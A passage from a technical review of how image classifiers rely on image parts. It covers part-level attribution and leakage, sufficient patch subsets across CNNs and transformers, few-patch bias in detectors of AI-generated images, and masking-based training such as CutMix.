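Tomczyk and colleagues also ran each classifier with each region encoded separately, first with the classifier's weights unchanged and then after retraining its last layers. The rank correlation below compares each part's stated contribution with the measured effect of removing it, on 200 photographs. Deletion gain is how much better the stated ranking does than a random order.

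| Classifier | Normal accuracy | Regions encoded alone | After retraining | Rank correlation | Deletion gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 0.11 | 2.9 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 0.14 | 3.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 0.17 | 10.7 |
| Non-parametric prototypes | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% | 0.23 | 9.0 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 0.34 | 12.0 |
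| Sum-of-Parts | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 0.04 | 0.4 |

The first five classifiers lost between 33 and 82 points of accuracy, partly because these networks had never processed a region alone. PDiscoFormer recovered nearly all of its accuracy after retraining, so its regions contained most of the evidence it needed. ProtoViT recovered little, partly because of the regions it uses. With the parts that Tomczyk and colleagues had discovered, it reached 44.8%.

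The paper's own classifier, IsoPartFormer, encodes each of six discovered parts and each pair of parts separately, then adds up the results. Its accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 92.6% for the same design with unrestricted attention. Its rank correlation was 0.94, against at most 0.34 for the others. Much of this advantage follows from the design, since masking a part can change only its own term and the terms for pairs that include it. In a separate experiment that used a frozen network and kept the parts the same, isolating the parts raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.85 and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

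However, low leakage does not guarantee that a model's stated contributions predict the effect of masking. Sum-of-Parts, the model of You and colleagues, already encodes its groups of features separately and had conflation of only about 2%, but its stated contributions hardly predicted that effect. This may be because it chooses new groups for every image, so masking a region may also change the groups.

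IsoPartFormer's deletion gain of 15.7 was not far above PDiscoFormer's 12.0, although its rank correlation was much higher (0.94 versus 0.34). The comparison is rough because the gains come from different classifiers, but it suggests that a part-level deletion curve can look good even when most of the stated contributions are in the wrong order.

Leakage can also distort the part masks. If a fragment of the head contains information about the whole bird, a program that discovers parts by predicting attributes can succeed without outlining the entire head. When Aniraj and colleagues added a second stage that processes each discovered part in isolation, the masks expanded, and their agreement with the annotated parts of CUB birds rose from 50 to 74 out of a possible 100. Using the original, smaller head mask leaves some of the real head visible, which makes the curve too flat.

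The same mismatch appears in medical images. Aniraj and colleagues applied RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, to images in which radiologists had outlined signs of disease. The part that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped the outlined area in 53% of cases with late masking and 62% with early masking. Training with the second stage raised the overlap rate to 76%.

### Masking a part inside the network

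If an experimenter masks the pixels before the network runs, leakage can distort the ranking but can't restore the masked evidence. Masking inside the network is riskier because other locations may already contain a copy of that evidence. The same concern applies to the slots that Behrad and colleagues removed after the network had processed the entire photograph.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how quickly masking inside the network stops working. They ran a classifier on a picture and on a version without one cue, such as the background. At a chosen layer, they then replaced the first run's features at the cue's location with those from the second run, and let the network finish. Their measure of success at layer $l$ is

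$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_c^{(l)}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^{-})}$$

where $z_c(x)$ is the class logit for the original picture, $z_c(x^{-})$ the logit without the cue, and $z_c^{(l)}$ the logit after the replacement. If the logit is 10 with the cue and 6 without it, a replacement that lowers it to 6.4 has a $W_l$ of 0.9. One that lowers it only to 9.6 has a $W_l$ of 0.1.

They call it *lock-in* when this value falls below a threshold and stays there for several layers. Lock-in occurred in 86% to 93% of the cases they tested, in both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Its median starting point was 57% to 66% of the way through the network. In most cases, the cue's influence began to spread to other locations while local replacement still worked.

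The paper's subtitle states that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", meaning removed from the internal features. Wang and Lu kept only cases in which removing the cue from the picture lowered the logit. Some lock-in is unavoidable, because in a transformer that takes its answer from a separate class token, replacing the image tokens after the last layer can't change the answer. The useful finding is how early lock-in happens. The cues were backgrounds and accompanying objects, so the depth at which it happens may differ for a part such as a bird's head. An experimenter who wants to remove a part completely should still do so before the first layer.

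### Whether named parts are the classifier's units

The features a classifier uses may not match the parts people name. Suppose it recognizes a bird species by a dark stripe that runs from the head down the neck. The head and neck will look redundant if half the stripe is enough, and jointly necessary if the classifier needs all of it, although the stripe is a single feature. A part can also be much larger than the feature it contains. If the classifier uses only a small red patch on the head, the curve will show that the head matters but not how little of it the classifier uses. Splitting the top-ranked part and repeating the test can reveal such a patch.

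*Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (Dadras, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared regions that people chose with regions that affect a classifier. Three experts in art and design marked the regions that made a photograph fit a label such as "diagonal" or "symmetric". Blurring these regions lowered the class logit of a ResNet-50 by 1.02 on average, compared with 0.16 for random masks of equal area.

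Blurring the regions chosen by a second network, which was trained to imitate human masks, lowered the logit by 1.16, more than blurring the experts' regions did. The network's regions had an overlap score of only 0.60 with the experts', where 1 is a perfect match. Another set of masks had a higher score, 0.67, but lowered the logit by only 0.55. Mask size may explain some of the difference, because 39% of the average mask in the first set lay outside the human region, compared with 7% in the second. Dadras and colleagues report an area-matched control only for the human masks, so their results can't separate the effect of size from that of location.

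Lists of body parts also leave out the background, so a curve that masks only heads, wings and tails would miss its effect on the classifier. Eisenberg and colleagues tested their classifier on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. When the classifier used only the bird segments, average accuracy barely changed, from 84.7% to 84.1%. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 70.5% to 78.1%, so the background had been misleading the classifier in those pictures.

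## How image architectures differ in their use of parts

Researchers can compare how much different networks depend on a few parts by using the same ranking of image parts for all of them. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, took this ranking from BagNet, a version of ResNet-50. BagNet scores each small patch of an image separately and averages the scores, so it ignores how the patches fit together. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, it still had the correct class among its top five answers for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. Because its logit is a plain average, its heat map shows exactly how much each patch contributed to BagNet's own answer.

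Brendel and Bethge used these heat maps to mask the 100 highest-ranked squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13% of the image, and tested four ordinary convolutional networks on the masked images. The table gives the average probability that remained for the leading class. DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference image back to the pixels, and Integrated Gradients ranked the squares separately for each network.

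| Ranking | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-169 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 0.151 | 0.263 | 0.326 | 0.371 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.162 | 0.379 | 0.423 | 0.479 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.250 | 0.492 | 0.515 | 0.580 |

The four networks ended in the same order under all seven rankings, with VGG-16 lowest. Masking by the BagNet ranking did more damage than masking by the networks' own maps, which suggests that ordinary networks also rely heavily on small local features. However, the masks leave many small holes in the picture, and VGG-16 may simply tolerate holes less well than the deeper networks.

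A second experiment tested whether the effects of separate patches add up. Brendel and Bethge replaced every second patch in every second row with its mean colour, first one patch at a time and then all together. If $z$ is the class logit and the logit is a sum over patches, then

$$z(x) - z(x_{\setminus\{1,\dots,n\}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(z(x) - z(x_{\setminus i})\right)$$

where the left side is the loss from masking all $n$ patches and the right side adds up the separate losses. In VGG-16, the two sides correlated closely for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. The deeper networks showed stronger interactions. VGG-16 therefore seems to add up local evidence, with a large share of it in a few places.

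### Half the image missing

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided ImageNet photographs into 196 patches and set a random selection to zero, without ranking them first. With half the patches removed, DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, still classified 70% of the photographs correctly. ResNet-50, a convolutional network of about the same size, classified only 0.1% correctly, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-B, a larger transformer, still classified 37% correctly with 90% of the image removed.

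The masking results do not establish that the transformer spreads its evidence widely while ResNet-50 relies on a few parts. A random mask that hides half the patches leaves any particular patch visible half the time, so if ResNet-50 needed just one patch per image, its accuracy should have fallen from about 76% to 38%. To reach 0.1% through lost evidence alone, it would have to need nine or ten particular patches at once in every image, which would be joint reliance rather than dependence on one part.

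The other explanation is that the fill itself causes ResNet-50's errors. This is the missingness bias that leads older convolutional networks to classify blacked-out photographs as crosswords. In another experiment that supports this explanation, Naseer and colleagues shrank each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black canvas of the normal size. No part of the picture was missing, but ResNet-50 classified only 5.4% correctly, compared with 62.9% for DeiT-S. Shrinking also removes detail and makes the object smaller, so the black canvas may not account for the whole drop.

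Larger patches narrowed the gap considerably. Naseer and colleagues suggest that large patches at high masking rates remove all the useful cues, which would hurt both kinds of network. Large patches also create fewer artificial edges, so they may cause fewer errors in a network that confuses such edges with objects.

Training also affects how well a model handles masking. The DeiT models were trained on heavily altered photographs, and *MixPro* (2023) reports that a DeiT-S trained with a different way of mixing images did better than the standard version at every level of masking. Both versions had the same architecture, so architecture cannot explain the improvement.

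Which network is more robust can depend on what the masked patches contain. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) found that ordinary corruption of patches changed DeiT's predictions less often than ResNet's, but adversarial patterns changed them more often. Naseer and colleagues, however, found transformers more robust to a universal adversarial patch, a single pattern designed to work on many images.

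### Searching for sufficient sets

A different approach is to ask which small groups of parts are enough on their own. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, call these groups *sufficient input subsets*. Their search works backwards from the complete image:

1. Mask the pixel whose removal lowers the class probability least.
2. Repeat on the altered image until every pixel is masked, and record the order.
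3. Restore the pixels in reverse order until the probability reaches a chosen threshold. The restored pixels form one sufficient set.
4. Mask that set in the original image and search the remaining pixels for another, until they can no longer reach the threshold.

Working backwards from the full image keeps parts that the classifier uses only in combination, which a search from an empty image can miss. Carter and colleagues also show that for a simple function where any one of several groups of features is enough, the search finds each group separately. For another where all the groups are necessary, it returns one set containing them all.

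In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept only the 5% of pixels that progressive masking would remove last from each CIFAR-10 photograph, about 51 of 1,024. A ResNet18 classified these sparse images with 94.8% accuracy, almost the same as the 95.2% for complete images. With a random 5% of the pixels, it did no better than guessing. Four people shown images with only the selected 5% averaged 19.2% accuracy.

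Carter and colleagues call this *overinterpretation*, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class where a person sees nothing meaningful. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of only 9% of the image to give its answer with 90% confidence. The sufficient pixels were mainly on the edge of the plate and the table in a picture of a pizza, and in the sky in a picture of a traffic light.

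A search over single pixels may find patterns that exploit one network's quirks. Another ResNet18, trained from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the CIFAR-10 subsets correctly. The researchers argue that the subsets are still real evidence, because new networks trained only on such subsets reached about 95% accuracy on the corresponding test images. But the first network's predictions determined which pixels remained, so the pixels' positions could reveal the class to a new network, as mask outlines can in ROAR.

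Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched over large patches instead, using a grid of 7 by 7. A minimal sufficient set $N$, in the sense used earlier, meets two conditions:

$$f(x_N) \ge 0.9\, f(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x_n) < 0.9\, f(x) \ \text{ for every smaller set } n \subset N$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class probability for the whole image, and $f(x_N)$ is the probability when only the patches in $N$ are visible. No patch can be dropped from a minimal set, but another set elsewhere in the image may have fewer patches.

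There are about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ combinations of 49 patches, so Shitole and colleagues used a *beam search*, which keeps only a few promising combinations at a time. It starts with the highest-ranked patches of an attribution map. At each step it adds one of the next 15 patches in the ranking to each combination, runs the classifier on the results, and keeps the best few. A combination is finished when it reaches 90% of the full score. The method depends less on a single ranking than a deletion curve does, but it still uses the map to choose which patches to try.

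For a VGG network, 80% of ImageNet photographs had a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the image. The ten patches that Grad-CAM ranked highest were sufficient for only about 50%. The classifier could therefore work from less of the image than Grad-CAM's ranking suggested.

It is less clear how often such sets can substitute for one another. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.9 sets per image when no two sets share a patch, but in their breakdown 79% of images have one set and 15% have two, which gives an average closer to 1.2. By that breakdown, few images contain two completely separate groups of patches that are each enough.

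Shitole and colleagues display the results as a *structured attention graph*. Each minimal set is at the top of the graph, with arrows to the sets that remain when one more patch is removed. Each set is labeled with its score. They tested whether the graph helps people predict the effect of masking by asking participants ten questions about which of two partly covered images would get the higher score. Participants with a graph averaged 8.6 correct answers, while those with a Grad-CAM map averaged 5.3, close to the 5 expected from guessing.

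### Counting sets in different networks

Jiang and colleagues used this search to compare architectures on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, filling masked patches with blur. They then removed patches from each minimal set and counted the smaller subsets that kept at least half of the full score. The networks date from 2022 or earlier, and most have only 20 to 30 million parameters. The distilled networks learned partly by imitating the outputs of a convolutional network.

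| Network | Type | Sets per image | Patches per set | Subsets keeping half the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Older convolutional | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | Older convolutional | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | Same design, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Newer convolutional | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
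| DeiT-S, distilled | Transformer | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| LeViT-256 | Distilled transformer | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

Swin-T usually lost confidence gradually as patches were removed from a sufficient set. VGG19 and LeViT-256 had far fewer partial sets that kept half the score than Swin-T did, though LeViT-256 had a larger number of complete sets than VGG19. ConvNeXt-T is convolutional and has a count of partial sets close to Swin-T's, so the difference isn't simply between convolution and attention. Newer training also gave ResNet50 more sets, and smaller ones, without changing its basic design.

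The averages exaggerate the difference for a typical photograph. A set of eight patches has 254 smaller non-empty subsets, so 8.9 such sets have at most about 2,260 in total. Swin-T's average is more than three times that. Much of it probably comes from images with larger sets, because each extra patch roughly doubles the number of subsets. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the networks use similar features in many images and that the differences are overall trends.

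The fill also affects the counts. Replacing the blur with zeros cut Swin-T's count from 7,268 to 1,374 and ConvNeXt-T's from 5,360 to 769, but ResNet50's only from 297 to 234. Swin-T still had about six times as many subsets as ResNet50, down from 24 times, but its sets now averaged 7.0 patches, fewer than ResNet50's 7.7. Transformers therefore keep more of their score on partial evidence with both fills, but need larger sets only with the blur.

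The same results help explain why ResNet-50 collapsed in the random masking test. It could keep 90% of its score with fewer than 8 of the 49 patches visible and the rest set to zero, as long as those were the right patches. Random masking removed some of the right patches and also scattered holes through the rest of the image, which this kind of network probably handles worst.

### The effect of normalisation

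To find out why ConvNeXt and Swin had so many partial sets, Jiang and colleagues changed one design feature at a time and retrained the networks. They first gave ConvNeXt-T smaller filters, so that each layer combined information from a smaller area. They then changed its *normalisation* layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range. ConvNeXt-T normally uses layer normalisation, which rescales all the channels together for each image. They replaced this with either group normalisation, which rescales groups of channels together, or batch normalisation, which is common in older convolutional networks and rescales each channel separately using many images.

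| ConvNeXt-T version | Sets per image | Patches per set | Subsets keeping half the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Smaller filters, layer normalisation | 9.3 | 6.6 | 3,090 |
| Smaller filters, group normalisation | 6.6 | 8.0 | 7,477 |
| Smaller filters, batch normalisation | 9.3 | 6.5 | 673 |

Batch normalisation cut the number of subsets by 78%, while the number and average size of the minimal sets stayed almost the same. It also cut the number of subsets by 78%, from 4,276 to 943, in a Swin-T with smaller attention windows. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point in each case.

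Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation allows a few channels to dominate the prediction because it does not rescale the channels relative to one another. Removing the patch that activates one of these channels then greatly lowers the network's confidence. This fits their measurements, in which the strongest channels stood out much more in the versions with batch normalisation.

Distillation also lowers the count. It reduced DeiT-S's from 2,408 to 468 even though the network kept its layer normalisation. Jiang and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds for several main networks, including Swin-T and both versions of DeiT-S, and the differences remained. They did not repeat it for the normalisation variants, but the 78% fall in both designs is much larger than the variation between seeds for Swin-T.

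### How the terms match

The gradual loss of confidence that Jiang and colleagues call *compositional* is close to additive reliance. In the additive woodpecker classifier, each minimal set of five parts contains 15 smaller subsets that keep half the score. The minimal sets of the concentrated, joint and redundant classifiers contain no such subsets. A large number of these subsets is therefore good evidence of something like additive reliance.

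A small number is weaker evidence against it, because the count uses probabilities. In the saturated classifier described earlier, any two of the six parts are enough, so there are 15 minimal sets, each with only two smaller subsets that keep half the score. Many small sets with few useful subsets would suggest what Jiang and colleagues call *disjunctive* behaviour, even though the logit is a plain sum. This may be why VGG-16 looked nearly additive when Brendel and Bethge measured its logits, while the similar VGG19 had few partial sets by Jiang and colleagues' count.

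Disjunctive behaviour resembles redundant reliance because the network can answer from any of several sets of patches, but those sets can overlap. If all 12 or 13 of LeViT-256's sets for a picture included the woodpecker's head, masking the head would break every set, and the deletion curve would fall at the first step. Redundancy therefore depends less on the number of sets than on the smallest number of patches that must be masked to break them all. A network can also be both compositional and disjunctive, like ConvNeXt-T, which has many small sets and thousands of useful subsets.

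### Do different networks use the same parts?

Two networks can need the same number of patches but rely on different ones. In *cross-testing*, Jiang and colleagues compute an attribution map for one network and use it to draw the insertion curve of another. They rescale each score so that 0 is the network's average confidence on fully blurred images and 1 is its average confidence on intact ones. The maps come from iGOS++, which searches for the regions that most affect the score.

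| Map made for | Tested on VGG19 | Tested on ConvNeXt-T | Tested on Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.944 | 0.823 | 0.824 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.651 | 0.947 | 0.749 |
| Swin-T | 0.715 | 0.796 | 0.943 |

Each network did best with its own map. VGG19's map also worked fairly well for the newer networks, but their maps worked less well for VGG19. Jiang and colleagues conclude that older convolutional networks use fewer features, and that newer networks probably use most of those features along with others. Distillation brought transformers closer to their convolutional teachers. ResNet50 scored 0.844 with the map from the distilled DeiT-S and 0.758 with the map from the ordinary DeiT-S.

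Part of the asymmetry may come from the quality of the maps. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with Score-CAM, a method that weights a network's internal feature maps by their effect on the class score. ConvNeXt-T scored 0.752 with VGG19's map but only 0.632 with its own. A network's own map should not do worse than another network's if both are accurate, so Score-CAM seems to have ranked ConvNeXt-T's parts poorly. The iGOS++ results are more convincing because each network scored best with its own map.

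Networks overlap much more in the regions they rely on than in the individual pixels. The sparse pixel subsets that Carter and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 failed on another network with the same architecture, while the coarser iGOS++ maps transferred fairly well even between a convolutional network and a transformer. A sufficient set of patches is therefore more likely than a sufficient set of pixels to contain evidence that many networks can use.

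### Newer networks

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no repeat of these set counts on current self-supervised, vision-language or large multimodal models. The figures for Swin-T and LeViT-256 therefore shouldn't be applied to today's models, especially since changes in training altered the results so much. Computing time may be one obstacle to repeating the counts. Jiang and colleagues needed an average of 765 seconds on one graphics processor to find all the partial sets for one image with Swin-T, or about 44 days for 5,000 images.

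The closest recent work, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), builds explanations from concepts instead of patches and looks for small sets of concepts that apply to many images. It tests a CLIP model, but the other four networks are versions of ResNet18 and VGG19.

Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, masked whole objects in a wider range of networks. Many classifiers average their final grid of features before choosing a class, but Karjauv applied the last layer to each grid cell separately. In Swin, at least one background cell gave the correct class in 89.2% of ImageNet photographs, but covering the object reduced this to 35.8%. In ResNet-50, the fall was only from 34.5% to 28.7%. Swin's background cells had apparently received information from the object, so a transformer's late features can make its evidence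 look more widespread than it is in the image. Jiang and colleagues masked the image itself, so this problem does not affect their counts.

Karjauv also tested frozen self-supervised and vision-language networks, each with a simple classifier added, on photographs of everyday scenes. With the objects covered, at least one background cell still gave the right class in 77.1% of images for DINOv2 and 73.3% for a CLIP transformer, down from 93.2% and 88.8%. Requiring only one correct cell makes the test easy to pass, particularly with a fine grid, and the result doesn't show how many parts the whole network needs.

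Depth may also affect how widely a network's evidence is spread across an image. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for using more layers. Strongly penalized networks used evidence from across the image, while less penalized ones focused on parts such as a dog's face. The strongly penalized networks were also less accurate, and when Butkus and colleagues compared networks of equal accuracy, only a small trend remained. This weakens the apparent conflict with the BagNet experiment, where the deeper networks were less sensitive to masking a few patches.

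## Detectors that rely on a few patches, and training that spreads evidence

Training can change how many parts a network uses even if its architecture stays the same. Detectors of AI-generated images are a useful test case because a generator produces every patch of a fully synthetic image, so traces of the process may appear anywhere in it. A detector that relies on a few patches therefore wastes most of the available evidence. A woodpecker classifier that does the same may not be wasting much, since much of a photograph may contain no information about the species.

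### Few-patch bias

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *All Patches Matter, More Patches Better*, report that existing detectors rely on a few patches, and call this *few-patch bias*. When they masked a single patch, accuracy fell by an average of 18.7% ± 4.1%. They don't state whether the drop is in percentage points or relative to the original accuracy. Their related plot shows recall, the share of synthetic images detected.

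In another test, one randomly chosen patch was copied across the whole image. Detectors still reached 90% accuracy on images from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. One patch can therefore be enough for detection, although hiding one patch can also substantially impair it.

To measure how much each patch matters, Yang and colleagues use the difference between the detector's two logits:

$$\delta = z_{\text{synthetic}} - z_{\text{real}} \qquad\qquad \text{CDE}_{ij} = \delta(x) - \delta(x_{\setminus (i,j)})$$

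Here $x_{\setminus (i,j)}$ is the image with the patch in row $i$ and column $j$ set to zero, and CDE stands for *controlled direct effect*. If masking a patch lowers $\delta$ from 5 to 2, the patch has an effect of 3. The effects of all the patches form an occlusion map for the difference between the logits.

In ordinary detectors, a few patches had large effects and most had small ones. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that once a detector can separate the training images by easy traces in some patches, there is little error left to correct, so it never learns the traces in the other patches.

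### Panoptic patch learning

Their remedy, *panoptic patch learning*, adds two steps to training:

1. *Randomized patch reconstruction.* A diffusion model makes a close copy of a real photograph. The program pastes a random half of the copy's patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, into the original and labels the result synthetic. Such images replace about 90% of the synthetic training images.
2. *Patch-wise contrastive learning.* The network represents each patch as a list of numbers. Training moves the lists for patches with the same label closer together and separates the lists for real and synthetic patches.

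If $d$ is the distance between two patches' lists, the loss for the pair is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} d^2 & \text{if both are real or both synthetic} \\ \max(0,\ 1-d^2) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so a real and a synthetic patch add nothing to the loss once they are at least 1 apart. This loss has a weight of 0.3 in training, and the ordinary classification loss has 0.7.

Yang and colleagues trained the detector on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on GenImage, a benchmark that covers that generator and seven others. With a CLIP backbone, its average accuracy was 97.2%, compared with 95.8% for the best earlier detector and 88.8% for UnivFD, an earlier detector that also uses CLIP. On Chameleon, a harder collection of images from websites, the CLIP version correctly classified 99.0% of the real images but only 17.3% of the synthetic ones.

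The table shows what happened on GenImage when they changed the first step and kept the second.

| Patches changed in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random half reconstructed | 97.2% |
| Upper half always reconstructed | 95.0% |
| Right half always reconstructed | 90.0% |
| Random 10% removed | 88.5% |
| Random 15% removed | 94.2% |
| Random 20% removed | 89.1% |

Random positions worked best, as the few-patch explanation predicts. But the detector trained with traces only in the upper half still did much better than UnivFD. Part of the gain may therefore come from the reconstructed photographs, which show the same kinds of scenes as the real ones, so the detector can't separate the classes by subject. The jump at 15% removal suggests that results vary considerably between training runs, so differences of a few points may mean little.

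### What the masking evidence supports

A black patch may itself push the detector toward "real" or "synthetic". If the patch's original content adds $e$ to $\delta$ and the black fill adds $b$, masking the patch lowers $\delta$ by $e - b$. When black pushes the detector toward "real", $b$ is negative, so masking lowers recall even at patches with no traces of a generator. Masking the same positions in real photographs would reveal this, because $\delta$ would fall there too.

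A constant $b$ raises or lowers the whole map but can't make it uneven. Yang and colleagues also compare detectors with a rescaled effect, $e^{\text{CDE}_{ij} - \text{CDE}_{\max}}$, in which any constant cancels out. But this measure depends on the scale of the logits. For example, effects of 4 and 2 become 1 and 0.14. If every logit were half as large, the detector would make the same decisions, but the rescaled values would be 1 and 0.37, so its use of patches would look more even.

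The size of the average drop is also hard to reconcile with reliance on very few patches. A 224-pixel image contains 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. If the detector needed one of them, masking a random patch would lower accuracy by 0.4 points. A loss of 18.7 points would require about 48 patches per image that were each necessary on their own. With a 4 by 4 grid, three such patches would be enough. Yang and colleagues tested several patch sizes but don't report a patch size for the average drop.

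Masking one patch at a time also misses evidence that other patches duplicate. The repeated-patch test avoids this problem, but it magnifies weak evidence. If a patch adds 0.05 to $\delta$, 256 copies could add 12.8.

The link between more even patch effects and better performance on new generators is partly correlational. DRCT has more high-effect patches than UnivFD and also performs better on new generators, but its training differs in other ways. Panoptic patch learning is closer to an experiment, but it changes the training images as well as the evenness of the effects. Its training images contain no holes, though, so if its effects are more even under black masks, training on masked images isn't the reason.

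### A separate loss for every patch

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method in *Look Closer*. They cut the image into 64-by-64-pixel crops, classify each crop separately, and average the probabilities only for the detector's final decision. During training, every crop has its own loss.

The alternative is to average the crops' logits first and calculate one loss for the image. Suppose a synthetic image has four crops, with logit differences of 8, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 and a cross-entropy loss of 0.13. With separate losses, the three uninformative crops each have a loss of 0.69 and the average loss is 0.52, so training continues to correct the detector on the crops it can't yet classify.

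The results on GenImage were as follows.

| Network | Whole image | Crops, one loss per image | Crops, one loss each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.1% | 72.4% | 95.4% |
| Xception | 79.4% | 80.2% | 95.2% |
| Swin-T | 77.8% | 77.7% | 93.6% |

Cropping made little difference until each crop had its own loss. This fits Yang and colleagues' explanation that a few easy patches can satisfy the training objective. The size of the gain is uncertain, though, because Zhang and colleagues chose the ResNet-50 version by its score on the evaluation images and could not fully reconstruct how they had chosen the others.

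They also varied the number of crops used for the final decision on a second benchmark. Accuracy was 87.3% with one crop, 91.8% with four, 93.0% with 64 and 92.7% with 256. These results resemble an insertion curve, but they need no fill because the network processes each crop alone. Accuracy rises early and then levels off, so most crops contain evidence that others can replace.

The detector still failed on many difficult images. Its best version caught 37.6% of the synthetic images in Chameleon, even though Zhang and colleagues chose that version for its Chameleon score. Accuracy on images from GauGAN, an older generator, was between 57% and 77%, depending on the network. JPEG compression reduced Swin-T's average on the second benchmark from 93.4% to 80.7%. Using more patches gives limited protection against compression because compression alters fine detail in all of them.

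### Hiding parts during training

The idea of changing the training images to spread evidence comes from earlier work on locating whole objects with a network trained only on class labels. The heat maps of such networks often cover a dog's face but miss its body, because the face is enough to classify the image as a dog.

*Hide-and-Seek* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2018) divides each training image into a grid and hides each square with a typical probability of one half. The hidden squares change each time the image is used, so the network must sometimes recognize a dog by its legs or tail. The hidden squares are filled with the data set's mean colour $\mu$, so a filter with weights $w$ gives $w^\top\mu$ there, which equals its average output on visible pixels. After this training, boxes drawn from AlexNet's heat maps matched the object in 58.8% of ImageNet photographs, up from 54.9%. Randomly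 removing single pixels instead reduced the figure to 42.2%. Singh and colleagues point out that scattered holes still leave the most useful parts recognizable.

*Adversarial erasing* uses a classifier's heat map to choose what to hide. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing*, train a classifier, erase the top 20% of its heat map from each training image, and train again. If a dog's head is erased, the next network may use the body. They repeat this until training no longer works well, then merge the erased regions into an outline of the dog. The procedure closely resembles ROAR, except that the new network is meant to use other evidence.

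*CutMix* leaves no empty holes. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, replace a rectangle of one training image with the same rectangle from another and mix the labels by area:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M) \odot x_B \qquad\qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda) y_B$$

where $M$ is 1 where image $A$ remains and $\lambda$ is the share of the area it keeps. A picture that is 60% dog photograph and 40% cat photograph has the label "0.6 dog, 0.4 cat". With a ResNet-50, CutMix raised the share of correctly located birds in CUB from 49.4% to 54.8%. *Cutout*, which covers a square with a constant colour, reached 52.8%.

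These location scores come from unmasked test images, so they are evidence of broader heat maps regardless of how well the network tolerates masks. Yun and colleagues' example pictures show the heat map moving to a Saint Bernard's belly when Cutout hides other parts. They are weaker evidence because the maps come from an ordinary ResNet-50, which could already use the belly without special training.

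### Tolerance of masks

Training on masked images may teach a network to use more parts, but it also makes masks familiar, and either change can flatten a deletion curve. The redundant classifier that seemed additive under an unfamiliar fill could have a flatter curve after training on that fill, even if it used no more parts than before.

*AGVBench* (2026), a benchmark for recognizing people by their veins, found that networks trained with Cutout or CutMix stayed accurate as random masks grew to cover half the image, while most others deteriorated quickly. This shows that networks trained this way tolerate missing regions, but not that they use more of the vein pattern. *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification* (2019) discusses the hypothesis that such training improves tolerance of hidden regions but not accuracy on ordinary test photographs, which rarely contain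 them. It found that accuracy on ordinary photographs also improves if each training batch contains several versions of the same image and the network is powerful enough.

Other work criticizes the masking tests themselves. *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification* (2021) concludes that common measures of robustness to occlusion are biased because altering an image can add artificial information. *On Pitfalls of Measuring Occlusion Robustness through Data Distortion* (Marcu, 2022) proposes iOcclusion as a fairer measure when nobody knows in advance what will cover the object.

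A simple check is to repeat the curve with a fill that none of the networks saw in training. Foliage cut from photographs could work for a network trained with grey squares, but CutMix already trains a network on pieces of other photographs, so noise or a flat colour would be better there.

Testing with a fill that the network never saw in training may not be enough, because a network that has learned to tolerate one fill may also tolerate others. Yun and colleagues found that CutMix networks, which never saw black holes in training, were almost as robust to them as Cutout networks. The check should therefore also mask an equal area of irrelevant background. Suppose that masking the woodpecker's head removes 4 logit units of evidence from an ordinary network, and that any unfamiliar fill lowers the logit by another 2. The table shows how much the logit falls for that network and for three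 possible results of training on grey masks.

| Network | Head, grey | Background, grey | Head, unseen fill | Background, unseen fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
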